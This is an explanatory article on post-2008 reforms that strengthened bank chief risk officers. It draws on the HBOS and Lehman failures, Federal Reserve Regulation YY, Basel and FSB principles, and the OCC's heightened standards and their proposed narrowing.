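# How Bank Chief Risk Officers Were Strengthened After the 2008 Financial Crisis

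## What a chief risk officer does, and why the post was weak before 2008

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive responsible for measuring and controlling risk across a whole bank, separate from the people who earn its revenue. Large banks in the United States and Britain already had CROs before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, but many of those banks still failed or needed public money. Over the following decade, lawmakers and supervisors in the United States, Britain and the European Union tried to give CROs real power through rules on access to the board of directors, dismissal, written risk limits and personal accountability.

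### Thin capital and rare losses

A bank borrows at low rates, mostly from depositors and other short-term lenders, and lends at higher rates to households and companies that may not repay. The gap between the two rates is largely its reward for bearing that risk. A bank that refused all risk would earn almost nothing, so banks don't hire CROs to eliminate it.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses first. Take a bank with £100 billion of loans, £95 billion of borrowing and £5 billion of capital. If the loans earn 6%, the borrowing costs 4% and running the bank costs £1.2 billion, the yearly profit is 6.0 − 3.8 − 1.2 = £1 billion, a 20% return on the shareholders' £5 billion. With £10 billion of capital behind the same loans, profit would be £1.2 billion and the return only 12%. Shareholders therefore have a reason to prefer less capital.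 But with only £5 billion of it, a 5% fall in the value of the loans leaves them with nothing and the bank insolvent. Banks usually fail before losses get that large, because lenders who suspect trouble withdraw their money.

Small, regular losses do little harm, since a bank can predict them and charge borrowers for them. The greater danger is tail risk, the chance of rare but very large losses, and ordinary bonus schemes reward people for taking it. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash. The position earns £2 million in nineteen years out of twenty and loses £60 million in the other, so on average the bank loses £1.1 million a year. A trader paid 10% of each year's profit collects £200,000 in every good year and repays nothing in the bad one. The chance of ten good years in a row is about 60%. During such a run, the trader looks talented, and so does the executive whose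 bonus depends on the desk's results.

Outsiders are badly placed to stop this. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, by the finance professors Ellul and Yerramilli, points out that creditors have little reason to watch a bank when they are protected by deposit insurance or expect a government rescue. A large bank's size also protects its managers from takeover, and even careful investors struggle to tell skill from a risk of rare, large losses that have not yet happened. This is the case for a check inside the bank. The paper also sets out a rival account of the crisis, in which managers judged risk from recent history and did not know what they were holding. Better measurement would help with that problem, but a bank also needs someone who can stop people who know the risk and want to take it anyway.

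### The officer's work

The CRO's staff first add up how much the bank has lent to each borrower, industry and country, and estimate how much its trading positions would lose if prices moved. A common tool is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. Analysts usually estimate it from past prices. Value-at-risk does not measure how large the loss will be on the day it is exceeded, so banks also run stress tests, which estimate losses in a specified disaster such as a collapse in house prices.

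These measurements are the basis for risk limits, which a given exposure may not exceed without escalation to someone more senior. The limits should follow from the bank's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kinds of risk its board has agreed in writing to take. The CRO also challenges individual deals, asking whether the price covers the risk and whether the bank already holds too much of the same kind of exposure. The CRO reports the results to the chief executive and the board. Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former CRO, told Banking Dive that the job is essentially to build the framework and challenge business leaders effectively.

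Banks describe the division of labour as three lines of defence. When a bank lends to a property developer, the lending team is the first line. It judges the developer and answers for the loan. The CRO's staff are the second line, also called independent risk management because they do not report to the businesses they check. They set the standards for such loans and monitor the total amount lent. Internal audit, the third line, checks afterwards whether the first two did their work.

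Histories of the profession usually name James Lam as the first person to hold the title of chief risk officer (CRO), at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in the early 1990s. He told Banking Dive that his task was to bring credit, interest-rate and market risk together under one person. The job grew to include operational risk (errors, fraud, broken systems) in the middle of the decade, after rogue traders had made headlines. Of the 72 large US bank holding companies that Ellul and Yerramilli followed, 40% had a CRO or an equivalent officer in 1994, and all did by 2008. Reformers therefore inherited an existing job, but they had to deal with the possibility, raised by Ellul and Yerramilli, that banks had appointed risk managers to satisfy supervisors and left the real power with trading desks and executives.

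### HBOS: a risk function without a veto

HBOS, the British bank created when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001, was close to running out of cash when it asked the Bank of England for emergency loans on 1 October 2008. Britain's two financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, reviewed the bank's internal papers and published their findings in 2015 in *The failure of HBOS plc*.

Nobody outside HBOS's lending businesses was checking whether its loans were any good, although the bank had a system of three lines of defence whose design the accountancy firm PwC had endorsed in 2004. Risk staff inside each division counted as part of the first line, and their pay depended on the division's performance. The heads of the Corporate and International divisions signed off large loans for each other. Group Risk, the second line, sampled loans after approval and tested whether the lenders had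 followed the procedure. Internal auditors, the third line, did not assess the quality of credit decisions because they believed that Group Risk or the business had the expertise to judge it.

The bank created the post of Group Risk Director, its version of the CRO, in January 2005. Three people held it in succession, none for more than 18 months and none with a specialist background in the bank's main risks. The first, Jo Dawson, came from sales. She later told a parliamentary commission that the role "was not an authority, it was an influence", and that Group Risk had no veto over any decision. When lending in the Corporate division reached a sector limit, the committee in charge typically raised the limit. The bank also had no board risk committee, which the Walker Review of bank governance told British banks in 2009 to set up.

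A lack of information also contributed. In May 2006 the group's credit risk committee asked how much HBOS had lent against property in total, and several businesses could not answer. The Corporate division was lending to commercial property companies and the Retail division to buy-to-let landlords, but nobody had a way to work out how far the two sets of loans would go bad together.

Some practitioners now give advice in nearly the same words Dawson used. Holmquist told Banking Dive that current thinking is that a CRO should "lead by influence, not by authority". That can work where executives are inclined to listen. HBOS appraised its executives against ten qualities that included courage, pace and an optimism that "believes the unbelievable", but not caution about risk. In 2005 the bank's supervisors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, told Dawson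 that the key test was whether Group Risk could get the divisions to stop doing things. The FCA and PRA's evidence suggests that Group Risk mostly could not do this.

The best-known episode came just before Dawson's appointment, when HBOS made Paul Moore, its head of Group Regulatory Risk, redundant in December 2004. Moore had opposed her appointment. He complained to the FSA, among other things, that the chief executive, James Crosby, had broken the bank's personnel policies in dismissing him, that Dawson was not fit for the post, and that the Retail division resisted challenge from his team. The FSA delayed Dawson's approval and made sure HBOS commissioned an outside inquiry, which the bank gave to KPMG, its own auditor.

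KPMG's investigators spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. They reported in April 2005 that Moore's relationships with senior colleagues were a key factor in his removal, and that they had seen no evidence that he lost his post for doing his job too well. They told the FSA that the non-executive directors had criticised him so strongly that the case against him was largely incontestable. The FCA and PRA later judged the choice of KPMG inappropriate even by the standards of the time, but they found the inquiry comprehensive and recorded that Moore had not objected to the firm at the outset.

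The story became public in February 2009, when Moore gave written evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast* quotes him as writing that his job had felt like being in a rowing boat and trying to slow down an oil tanker. Crosby resigned from the FSA, where he had become deputy chairman.

Moore's quarrel was with the Retail division of HBOS, and he told the FSA at the time that he got on well with the other divisions. The losses that brought down the bank came from elsewhere. In the UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013), Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, attributed them to Corporate, International and Treasury, and said that together they would have made the bank insolvent however it was funded. The evidence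 therefore does not show that Moore foresaw the collapse, and keeping him might have changed little. His case matters because the chief executive could easily remove a senior risk manager, and the inquiry into the removal relied heavily on what the bank's own directors and executives thought of Moore. By the end of 2005, the three most senior and qualified people in risk at HBOS had all gone.

### Lehman Brothers: limits that moved

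Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, measured its risks far better than HBOS did. But on 15 September 2008 it filed for bankruptcy, which CNNMoney (2010) described as the largest such filing in financial history. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why Lehman failed, and his team reviewed about 35 million pages of documents. Valukas summarized his findings for Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010).

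Every day Lehman's staff compared the firm's total risk with a firm-wide limit. Lehman had assured the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its main regulator, in writing that the limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, a stake in Archstone, which owned apartment buildings. Managers could see beforehand that the deal would break the limit, but they went ahead and then raised the limit. Lehman was persistently over its limits again in the second half of 2007, and management ended the breach at the end of the year by raising them once more.

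Lehman also had a cap on the size of any single transaction, but management decided in late 2006 to disregard it because it had kept the firm out of profitable deals. By July 2007 the firm had committed to about 30 deals above the cap. Its stress tests left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial real estate. Every test that Lehman shared with the SEC showed a possible loss below $4 billion. When staff experimented in 2008 with including the missing assets, one test showed a loss of $9.4 billion and another showed $13.4 billion.

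Valukas called Lehman's governance procedures adequate, although he also found that in 2006 and 2007 the risk function reported to the head of a business line, contrary to the SEC's rule. A better reporting line alone probably would not have saved the firm. The board received reports that Lehman had exceeded its risk limits, though not always promptly or in enough detail. Because senior managers knew they were over the limits and expected the deals to make money, Valukas found no viable legal claim against them over the investment decisions. The SEC learned in October 2007 that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit the firm had recently raised. SEC staff asked whether the breach had gone through the proper internal channels but took no further action.

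### The supervisors' comparison and the official diagnosis

While the crisis was still unfolding, seven supervisory agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States examined whether the firms that were doing better were run differently from the others. They sent a questionnaire to eleven large banks and securities firms, met their senior managers in November 2007, and published the comparison as the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

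Most of the losses came from securities built out of American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Managers at some firms spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge cheaply. Firms that did well distrusted the rating agencies and valued these securities themselves. Once the securities became hard to trade, these firms were also more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what it would fetch. Firms that did badly kept valuing the supposedly safest slices of the securities at or near face value while the underlying mortgages deteriorated. The Group suspected that business lines at some of these firms had been free to exceed their balance-sheet limits.

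The Group wrote that a risk function needs "sufficient authority" as well as independence, but it also reported that the independence of risk management had not come up as a problem at the firms the supervisors visited. The firms differed in how much their risk managers dealt with the people running the businesses, and risk managers at the firms in greater difficulty did so less. An independent CRO who has little contact with the traders may therefore know very little about what they are doing.

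The sample of eleven firms is small, and the judgements rest mainly on interviews that supervisors held with firms they oversaw. The Group also warned that it had finished its analysis before the turmoil ended. Its second report (Senior Supervisors Group, 2009) discussed large firms that had since failed or had to negotiate their own sale.

The American government's official inquiry, the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reported in January 2011, two years after Congress set it up. Its majority blamed lax regulation, heavy borrowing and an ill-prepared government. It separately concluded that "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many of the most important institutions were a key cause of the crisis, a passage quoted in Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. One of the majority's examples was Citigroup. Worth's *Lessons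 from the Fall* highlights what the bank's former chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Commission about a $40 billion holding of mortgage securities, which he said "would not in any way have excited my attention".

Only six of the ten commissioners agreed with this. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions* lists two dissents, one by Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, and the other by Peter Wallison. The first put more weight on a credit bubble that had spread well beyond the United States, and the second blamed American housing policy. If either dissent is right, stronger risk officers would have made some banks safer without preventing the crisis. Congress had already passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, six months before the Commission reported, and the act required large bank holding companies to have board risk committees.

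## Access to the board and the board risk committee

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to make larger publicly traded bank holding companies set up a board risk committee. The committee had to oversee risk management across the company. It had to include at least one member who had managed risk at a large, complex firm, and as many independent directors as the Federal Reserve thought appropriate.

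The Fed itself added the requirement for a chief risk officer, which section 165(h) does not mention. It did so under section 165(b), which required it to set stricter risk-management standards for companies with $50 billion or more in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations*, the 2014 notice announcing the final rule, sets out the objections that banks and others raised to each requirement and the Fed's answers.

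In the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, 12 CFR 252.22 sets the rules for companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and 12 CFR 252.33 sets them for companies with $100 billion or more. The duties are almost identical, except that committees at the larger companies are also responsible for liquidity risk, the risk of running out of cash.

### From the CRO's report to a decision

Suppose a holding company with $80 billion in assets limits its loans to office developers to $4 billion. Its risk staff find that these loans have reached $4.5 billion while office vacancies are rising. The Federal Reserve makes the CRO of a company this size responsible for overseeing company-wide limits and how they are monitored, so the CRO is responsible for catching this breach.

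The CRO reports directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The committee must meet, and receive a regular report from the CRO, at least once a quarter. If a breach appears just after a meeting, the next scheduled one could be almost three months away, and the committee will meet sooner only if someone decides that the matter is urgent. One commenter asked the Federal Reserve to specify what should happen when risk levels rise. The Fed preferred to let each company write its own procedures, provided that the CRO reports material risks to the board or the committee.

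The CRO must also resolve "risk-management deficiencies in a timely manner", a heavy duty for someone who does not run the lending business. The Fed's first draft would have given the CRO "direct" oversight of tasks such as setting limits and testing controls. Banks objected that CROs work through the business units, and the Fed dropped "direct". In the example, the CRO can press the head of property lending to stop making new loans, but nothing in Regulation YY lets the CRO order it.

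If that fails, the matter goes to the committee, which approves the company's risk policies, reviews them periodically and oversees how the company carries them out. It does not approve individual loans. The directors might respond to the breach by telling management to bring the loans back under $4 billion, asking for more analysis, or agreeing to a higher limit. They must keep full records of their proceedings and risk-management decisions, including any decision to raise the limit.

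The risk committee reports directly to the full board. One commenter wanted the whole board to approve and oversee risk policy, arguing that risk deserves every director's attention. The Federal Reserve replied that boards routinely delegate such work and that Dodd-Frank called for a committee. It added that it expected the committee to bring significant matters to the other directors. The board can then accept the risk or instruct the chief executive to reduce the exposure.

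Regulation YY ensures that directors hear from the CRO but leaves them free to decide otherwise. Lehman continued to breach its limits even after its board received reports of breaches.

### Who sits on the committee

An independent director must chair the committee. The chair cannot be an officer or employee of the company, or have been one in the previous three years. Nor can the chair be an immediate relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that period. The chair must also meet the Securities and Exchange Commission's test of independence or, if the company has no shares on a national exchange, a stock exchange's equivalent test.

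The Fed required only the chair to meet this test. Two commenters asked for more independent directors, while others argued that having managers on the committee improves the discussion. The Fed encouraged companies to appoint more independent members, but said that directors with ties to the company could complement them. This rule therefore allows a chief executive who sits on the board to join the committee that hears the CRO's report, so a CRO might have to criticize the chief executive's favourite business with the chief executive present.

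At least one member of the risk committee must have experience in identifying, assessing and managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The draft rule had asked for broader "expertise", and banks complained that too few people would qualify. The final rule counts experience at a securities firm or an insurer if it is relevant to the company's risks. The Fed said it expected the other members to have a general understanding of risk management, but it rejected a request to require training because it thought the benefit would not justify the burden.

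One director with the right background is a weak safeguard. The CRO's staff may produce hundreds of pages on models, limits and stress tests, and the committee depends on that director to notice what is missing. The Fed partly acknowledged this when it wrote that it expects companies posing more risk to the financial system to have more members with a deeper understanding of risk management, but it still requires only one specialist.

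The Fed was firmer about keeping the committee separate. Several banks wanted to combine it with the audit or finance committee, or to split risk oversight among several committees. The Fed replied that overseeing a complex bank takes a lot of knowledge and time, and it required a committee with no other substantive job. It also said that large, complex banks commonly had such a committee already. If so, this part of the rule changed little at the biggest American banks and had more effect on the smaller banks it covered.

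The banks won a more important argument about what the committee is for. The draft required it to "document, review, and approve" the company's risk-management practices. Commenters said this would turn directors into managers, and the Fed changed "practices" to "policies". It also dropped a requirement that the framework the committee oversees include specific risk limits for each business line. There is a good case for these changes, because part-time directors cannot run a risk department. But a committee can now do everything the regulation requires while knowing fairly little about how much risk a particular trading desk is taking.

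### The size thresholds

The thresholds for the committee and for the CRO have different legal origins, and they have moved separately.

| | Board risk committee | CRO |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Publicly traded companies with $10 billion or more | No mention of the post, but stricter risk-management standards from $50 billion |
| Fed rule, 2014 | Publicly traded companies from $10 billion, all companies from $50 billion | $50 billion or more, from January 2015 |
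| Act of Congress, 2018 | Compulsory threshold for publicly traded companies rises to $50 billion | General threshold for stricter standards rises to $250 billion, with Fed discretion from $100 billion |
| Fed rule, 2019, still in force in December 2026 | $50 billion or more | $50 billion or more |

The main change that the 2018 Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act made to section 165 was to raise the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, while letting the Fed apply stricter standards from $100 billion (Federal Register, 2026). The Fed's 2019 rule nevertheless kept the threshold for both the risk committee and the CRO at $50 billion, so an $80 billion company still needs both. Publicly traded companies with between $10 billion and $50 billion no longer had to have a risk committee, and they had never been required to have a CRO.

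The Federal Reserve's requirements apply to a company from the first day of the ninth quarter after its average assets reach $50 billion, a delay of about two years. They stop applying once its assets have stayed below $50 billion for four quarters in a row. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk committee requirement for covered savings and loan holding companies* sets the same $50 billion threshold for companies that own savings institutions.

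None of these thresholds had changed by early December 2026. In July, the headings of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* still showed $50 billion and $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026) lists no rulemakings on risk committees or CROs from late November 2025 to mid-May 2026. An amendment to Regulation YY took effect on 2 November, but the Federal Reserve (2026) described it as a change to stress testing.

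The Fed may raise its thresholds. In *Supervision and regulation* (2026), her June testimony to Congress, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that fixed dollar thresholds catch banks that have merely grown with the economy. In September, *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, relayed a Reuters report that cited unnamed sources. They said the Fed was considering raising the $100 billion threshold to about $150 billion for some requirements, and the top threshold from $700 billion to about $1 trillion. Banks had complained that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in compliance staff, risk systems and reporting. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) also reported that the Fed planned to raise the thresholds. On 1 December, according to *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal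 and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes), Bowman told Congress that the Fed was still developing a proposal, which would adjust the thresholds in its own rules every five years.

The reported figures do not include the $50 billion threshold for risk committees and CROs. According to figures in 证券时报 (Securities Times), adjusting the $700 billion threshold for economic growth since 2019 would raise it to about $960 billion. The same adjustment would raise $50 billion to about $69 billion. But the Fed cannot raise the committee threshold for publicly traded companies on its own, because Congress wrote it into section 165(h). The CRO requirement is easier to relax because the Fed created it.

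### The international principles

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, recommended the CRO's double reporting line in *Principles for enhancing corporate governance* (2010), before the Federal Reserve adopted it. In a passage that the Fed quoted in 2014, the Committee accepted that a CRO might report to the chief executive, but said the CRO should also have access to the board and its risk committee "without impediment". The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries and some others, called for direct lines to both in its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* of February 2013.

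The FSB's document was a peer review, in which member countries examine one another's progress. It covered boards, risk management functions under a CRO, and the independent assessment of both, using answers from national authorities and from 36 banks and broker-dealers. The review found that the best practices at many of these firms had moved ahead of national guidance, and suggested that the firms might have acted to regain the confidence of markets rather than because regulators required it. This makes it harder to claim that the rules caused the improvement. Questionnaires can also show that a committee exists more reliably than they can show whether its members ask hard questions.

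In 2015 the Basel Committee replaced its 2010 text with *Corporate governance principles for banks*, which goes further than the Fed's Regulation YY in several places. It recommends that a majority of the risk committee's members be independent, and that its chair not also chair the board or any other committee. It also says the CRO should be able to meet the committee without executive directors present, and that the committee or the board should approve the CRO's budget. Regulation YY is stricter on one point, because it doesn't let the risk committee take on related work such as finance, which the Basel text allows.

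Neither the Basel Committee nor the FSB can pass laws, so a bank that ignores the Basel principles breaks no rule. They gain force when a national authority uses them. Commenters had criticized the double reporting line from several sides, but the Federal Reserve kept it in its 2014 rule, citing the Basel and FSB texts as one of its reasons. This made a 2010 recommendation a legal duty for American bank holding companies in January 2015. Supervisors can also use the principles when they examine a bank, by asking why its arrangements differ.

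Countries also come under some pressure, because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess national banking supervision against a separate Basel document, the *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*, which covers corporate governance and risk management. A poor grade embarrasses a government and can prompt it to tighten its rules. This process is slow, and the assessors judge the supervisor more than individual banks, so a country can earn good marks for its rules while some of its banks treat the CRO much as HBOS did.

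### What the second line can and cannot do

If a CRO reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive decides what the directors hear. This can do damage even when nobody intends to hide anything. A chief executive who isn't worried about a large mortgage holding, as Citigroup's Charles Prince wasn't, has no reason to raise it with the board. A CRO who sees the danger and also reports to the board can raise it anyway. The chief executive also has less to gain from suppressing bad news if the directors will hear it from someone else.

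Some commenters opposed the Federal Reserve's proposal that the CRO report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Some wanted the CRO to report only to the chief executive, because reporting to the board could weaken the CRO's influence over senior management. Others wanted the CRO to report only to the committee, free of managerial influence. Still others asked the Fed not to prescribe any structure. The Fed kept both reporting lines because it said they would help the board oversee risk management and might help information about risk travel through the company.

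The first objection deserves more weight than the Fed gave it in its short reply. In its comparison, the Senior Supervisors Group had already pointed to the danger of risk managers being cut off from the businesses. If executives come to see the CRO as the board's informant, they may stop sharing their plans early, when the plans are easy to change. But a CRO who reports only to the committee would probably be even more isolated. Two reporting lines seem to be the best available arrangement, although they leave the CRO with two bosses who may want different things.

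The CRO's reporting lines to the chief executive and the board risk committee are far from equal. The CRO may see the chief executive every day and the committee four times a year. Regulation YY does not specify who sets the CRO's budget, who draws up the committee's agenda, or whether the CRO may speak to the directors alone. A chief executive who dislikes the CRO's conclusions can refuse to pay for more analysts, ask to see the report before it goes out, or schedule it for the last ten minutes of a long meeting. The 2015 Basel principles on budgets and private sessions address some of these problems, as do rules on pay and dismissal, but a chief executive can still leave the CRO out of the conversations where business decisions are made.

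Chief risk officers need funding as well as access to the board, because they can only report information that the bank has collected. A weekly meeting with the board would not have helped at HBOS until the bank paid for systems that could add up its property loans across the group.

The double reporting line therefore helps most when the chief executive is keeping a risk from directors who would act on it, and much less when the directors know about the risk and are content with it because it is profitable.

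The Fed requires the US chief risk officers of some foreign banks to deal directly with its staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk-committee requirements for foreign banking organizations* applies to groups with at least $100 billion in assets worldwide but less than $100 billion in the United States. Those with $50 billion or more in the United States must appoint a US chief risk officer who works in the country. This officer reports to a US risk committee and, unless the Fed approves another arrangement, to the group's global CRO. The officer must also regularly update the Fed on material risks and meet its staff to assess compliance. If the bank does not meet the requirements, the Fed can restrict its American business. Sections 252.22 and 252.33 do not require the CRO of an American holding company to meet regularly with Fed staff.

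## The US standards for independent risk management at large national banks

The Federal Reserve's rules cover holding companies, but most lending takes place in the banks those companies own. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, has its own rules for how the large ones control risk, which bankers call the heightened standards. They are more detailed than the Fed's Regulation YY, especially on what should happen when a business unit wants to take more risk than the bank has agreed to.

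### From informal expectations to written guidelines

In 2010, the OCC began telling large banks informally, through its examiners, what it now expected of them. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2014) listed five of these "heightened expectations". The first was that directors preserve the "sanctity of the charter", meaning they should keep the bank itself safe and not run it simply as an extension of its parent company. The others concerned staffing and pay, risk appetite, the strength of audit and risk management, and directors' willingness to challenge executives.

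In September 2014 the OCC replaced the informal programme with written guidelines, which form appendix D to part 30 of its regulations. The OCC argued that written standards would give banks more certainty and make it easier for examiners to judge compliance. Its notice also cited the Financial Stability Board's 2013 review of risk governance.

The guidelines cover national banks, federal savings associations and insured federal branches of foreign banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They also cover a smaller bank if its parent company controls a covered bank. The OCC expected banks with $750 billion or more to comply on 10 November 2014, and gave those with $50 billion to $100 billion another 18 months.

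Each covered bank should have a formal, written risk governance framework that sets out who may take which risks, what the limits are, and which decisions the board has delegated to executives. Independent risk management designs the framework and updates it at least once a year, and the board or its risk committee approves it.

A bank may adopt its parent's risk framework if the two companies have substantially the same risks, which usually means that the bank holds at least 95% of the parent's assets. A bank below that threshold normally needs its own framework, unless it can persuade the OCC that the risks are alike for some other reason. The restriction is meant to stop a parent from endangering the bank, and its insured depositors, for the sake of the group's other businesses.

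### The duties of the three lines

In appendix D, the OCC defines the first of the three lines of defence broadly. A "front line unit" includes any part of the bank that is accountable for a risk and earns revenue or cuts costs, as well as the operations and technology staff who support those businesses. Each unit must continually assess its own risks, write policies that contain its own limits, follow the policies set by independent risk management, and report at least quarterly on whether it is complying with its limits.

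Independent risk management, the second line, looks at the bank's combined risks. It sets concentration limits, which cap the bank's total exposure to one borrower, industry or other common source of loss. It must also tell the chief executive and the directors about material risks, significant disagreements with a business unit, and units that ignore the framework.

Internal audit, the third line, keeps an inventory of the bank's activities and their risks, and assesses the whole framework at least once a year. In its reports to the board's audit committee, it should identify the cause of each material problem and judge how well the other two lines found and fixed it. Appendix D makes auditors responsible for finding out whether the people who were supposed to check loans did so, but not for approving the loans again. The auditors at HBOS had taken it for granted that these checks were done.

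The OCC calls the head of independent risk management the "chief risk executive". This officer ranks one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board and its committees. The board or its risk committee must approve the officer's appointment, removal and pay. No executive from a front line unit may oversee the risk staff, which rules out the reporting line that Lehman used in 2006 and 2007.

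A bank may have several chief risk executives, such as one for credit and another for operational risk. This can bring more expertise to each area, but it also makes it easier for the executives to miss a risk that spans two areas. The OCC addresses part of this problem by asking for data systems that can add up risks across the bank in normal times and under stress, which HBOS could not do.

The board has to hold management to the framework, though the OCC worded the duty to challenge management rather cautiously. Directors "should actively oversee" risk-taking, and they may rely on reports from independent risk management and internal audit to "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" decisions that could take the bank beyond its risk appetite. Each director should exercise independent judgement, and at least two should be independent of the bank and its parent. The board should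 also assess its own performance every year and run a continuing training programme for all directors, something the Fed had decided not to require of risk committees.

### When a business wants to exceed a limit

A hypothetical national bank has $80 billion in assets, $7 billion of tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' money) and $1 billion set aside for loan losses. The OCC's examiners call a group of related exposures a concentration if it exceeds 25% of tier 1 capital plus the money set aside for loan losses, which is $2 billion for this bank. The agency kept that definition when it revised its handbook in September, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Revised "Concentrations of Credit" Handbook Booklet* (2026). The bank has already lent $3.8 billion to office developers. That is a concentration, which is legal, and it is within the bank's own $4 billion limit for these loans.

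The head of property lending now wants to lend a developer $500 million, which would take the total to $4.3 billion. Her unit has to follow the limits set by independent risk management, so she asks the chief risk executive for a higher limit before signing the loan.

The chief risk executive can refuse to change the limit because his staff are responsible for the policy that contains it, although Appendix D does not give him an explicit veto over individual loans or set out a procedure for granting exceptions. His freedom to raise the limit is also restricted. Together, the concentration limits must keep the bank within its risk appetite statement, which the board or its committee reviews at least once a year. If the extra lending would push the bank past a limit in that statement, the directors have to change the statement first. A large increase in the concentration limit itself would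 probably also need their approval, since the OCC expects them to approve significant changes to the framework.

Suppose the chief risk executive opposes a loan because office vacancies are rising, and the head of the lending unit insists that it is safe. If the disagreement is significant, he must report it to the chief executive and to the board or its risk committee. If the chief executive sides with the head of lending, he must separately tell the directors that he and the chief executive disagree. Under the Fed's rule, the CRO reports to the directors regularly but has to decide how hard to press a disagreement with the chief executive. A large national bank's chief risk executive can point to a written instruction to report it, which makes doing so look less like disloyalty.

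The directors can tell management to turn down the loan, or they can agree to a higher limit. Appendix D does not stop a board from approving a bad risk, and a board that liked the profits could keep raising limits much as Lehman's managers did. But the directors would have heard the objection first, and the OCC could later ask them why they overruled it.

If the property unit makes the loan without waiting for an answer, the bank has a breach. Its procedures should then do the following:

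- identify the breach and grade it by its effect on the bank;
- determine when and how to inform the board, the unit's managers, independent risk management, internal audit and the OCC;
- produce a written description of how the bank has resolved the breach or will resolve it;
- hold people accountable, with consequences that reflect how large the breach was and how often such breaches happen.

The OCC lets each bank decide how serious a breach of its limits is. A bank could decide that an overshoot of $300 million, or 7.5% of the limit, is minor and does not need an immediate call to the directors. The directors should still learn of it within three months, because independent risk management reports to them on compliance with concentration limits at least quarterly. The bank should also take the unit's record into account when it sets pay.

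A chief risk executive who wants to avoid conflict can decide that a disagreement with the head of property lending isn't "significant" enough to report. Internal audit is supposed to notice when independent risk management neglects its duties and tell the audit committee, but auditors may find it hard to prove that someone should have objected and did not.

### How the OCC can enforce a guideline

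The OCC called the standards "enforceable" in its *Bulletin 2014-45* (2014), although they are guidelines and mostly use the word "should". The OCC can enforce them under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which Congress added in 1991 and which lets the agency set safety standards as either regulations or guidelines. The agency must demand a corrective plan from a bank that fails a standard set by regulation, but it can choose whether to demand one when the standard is a guideline, as *OCC Proposes Heightened Supervisory Standards* (2014) noted about the draft.

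If the OCC determines, from an examination or other information, that a bank has failed to meet the standards, it can require a compliance plan explaining what the bank will change and by when. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan, or fails to carry it out in some material respect, the OCC can order it to correct the weakness. The OCC can enforce the order in court and fine a bank that violates it.

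In the example, the bank does not break the law merely by lending $4.3 billion when its own limit is $4 billion. The OCC would look at whether the bank's system for catching and resolving breaches worked. It could accept the bank's own repairs, ask for a plan, or use its other powers against unsafe practices, which section 39 does not restrict. This flexibility lets examiners overlook harmless lapses, but it also makes the strength of the standards depend on the agency's willingness to use them.

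### The proposal to exempt all but eight banks

On 23 December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion. The OCC (2025) estimated that the number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight, and the number of banking groups that own them from 31 to five. The agency first considered $500 billion, but chose $700 billion to match a threshold in a recent rule on bank capital.

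The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations were highly complex or unusually risky, but it repeated its 2014 statement that it would do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

The agency's main reason was the "extreme prescriptiveness" it saw in its own guidelines. It said that only the largest and most complex banks pose enough risk to justify them, and that directors of other banks would have more time to understand their banks' main risks if they spent less time satisfying detailed standards. It also said examiners could spend less time on policies and paperwork and more on dangers that could cause large losses. The notice quoted Jeremy Newell, who told a congressional hearing in 2023 that supervision had become "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" and paid too little attention to banks' financial condition.

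The complaint that the standards are paperwork is partly right, because a bank can satisfy much of appendix D with well-kept documents. Group Risk at HBOS had similarly checked procedures and not the loans themselves. But some of the standards go beyond paperwork, because they concern who can stop a risky decision and who has to be told about it.

The savings look modest by the OCC's own estimates. It thought the most plausible total was about $67 million, or roughly $2.6 million for each of the 26 groups that would leave the system. Part of this comes from an assumed 3,776 hours of work a year at each group. The agency took that figure from its 2014 analysis, even though it cited its experience since then as a reason for the change. At $131 an hour, the time is worth about $495,000 per group, or $12.8 million in all. Most of the rest would come from employing fewer people, because banks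 might cut risk-management roles duplicated across the lines of defence.

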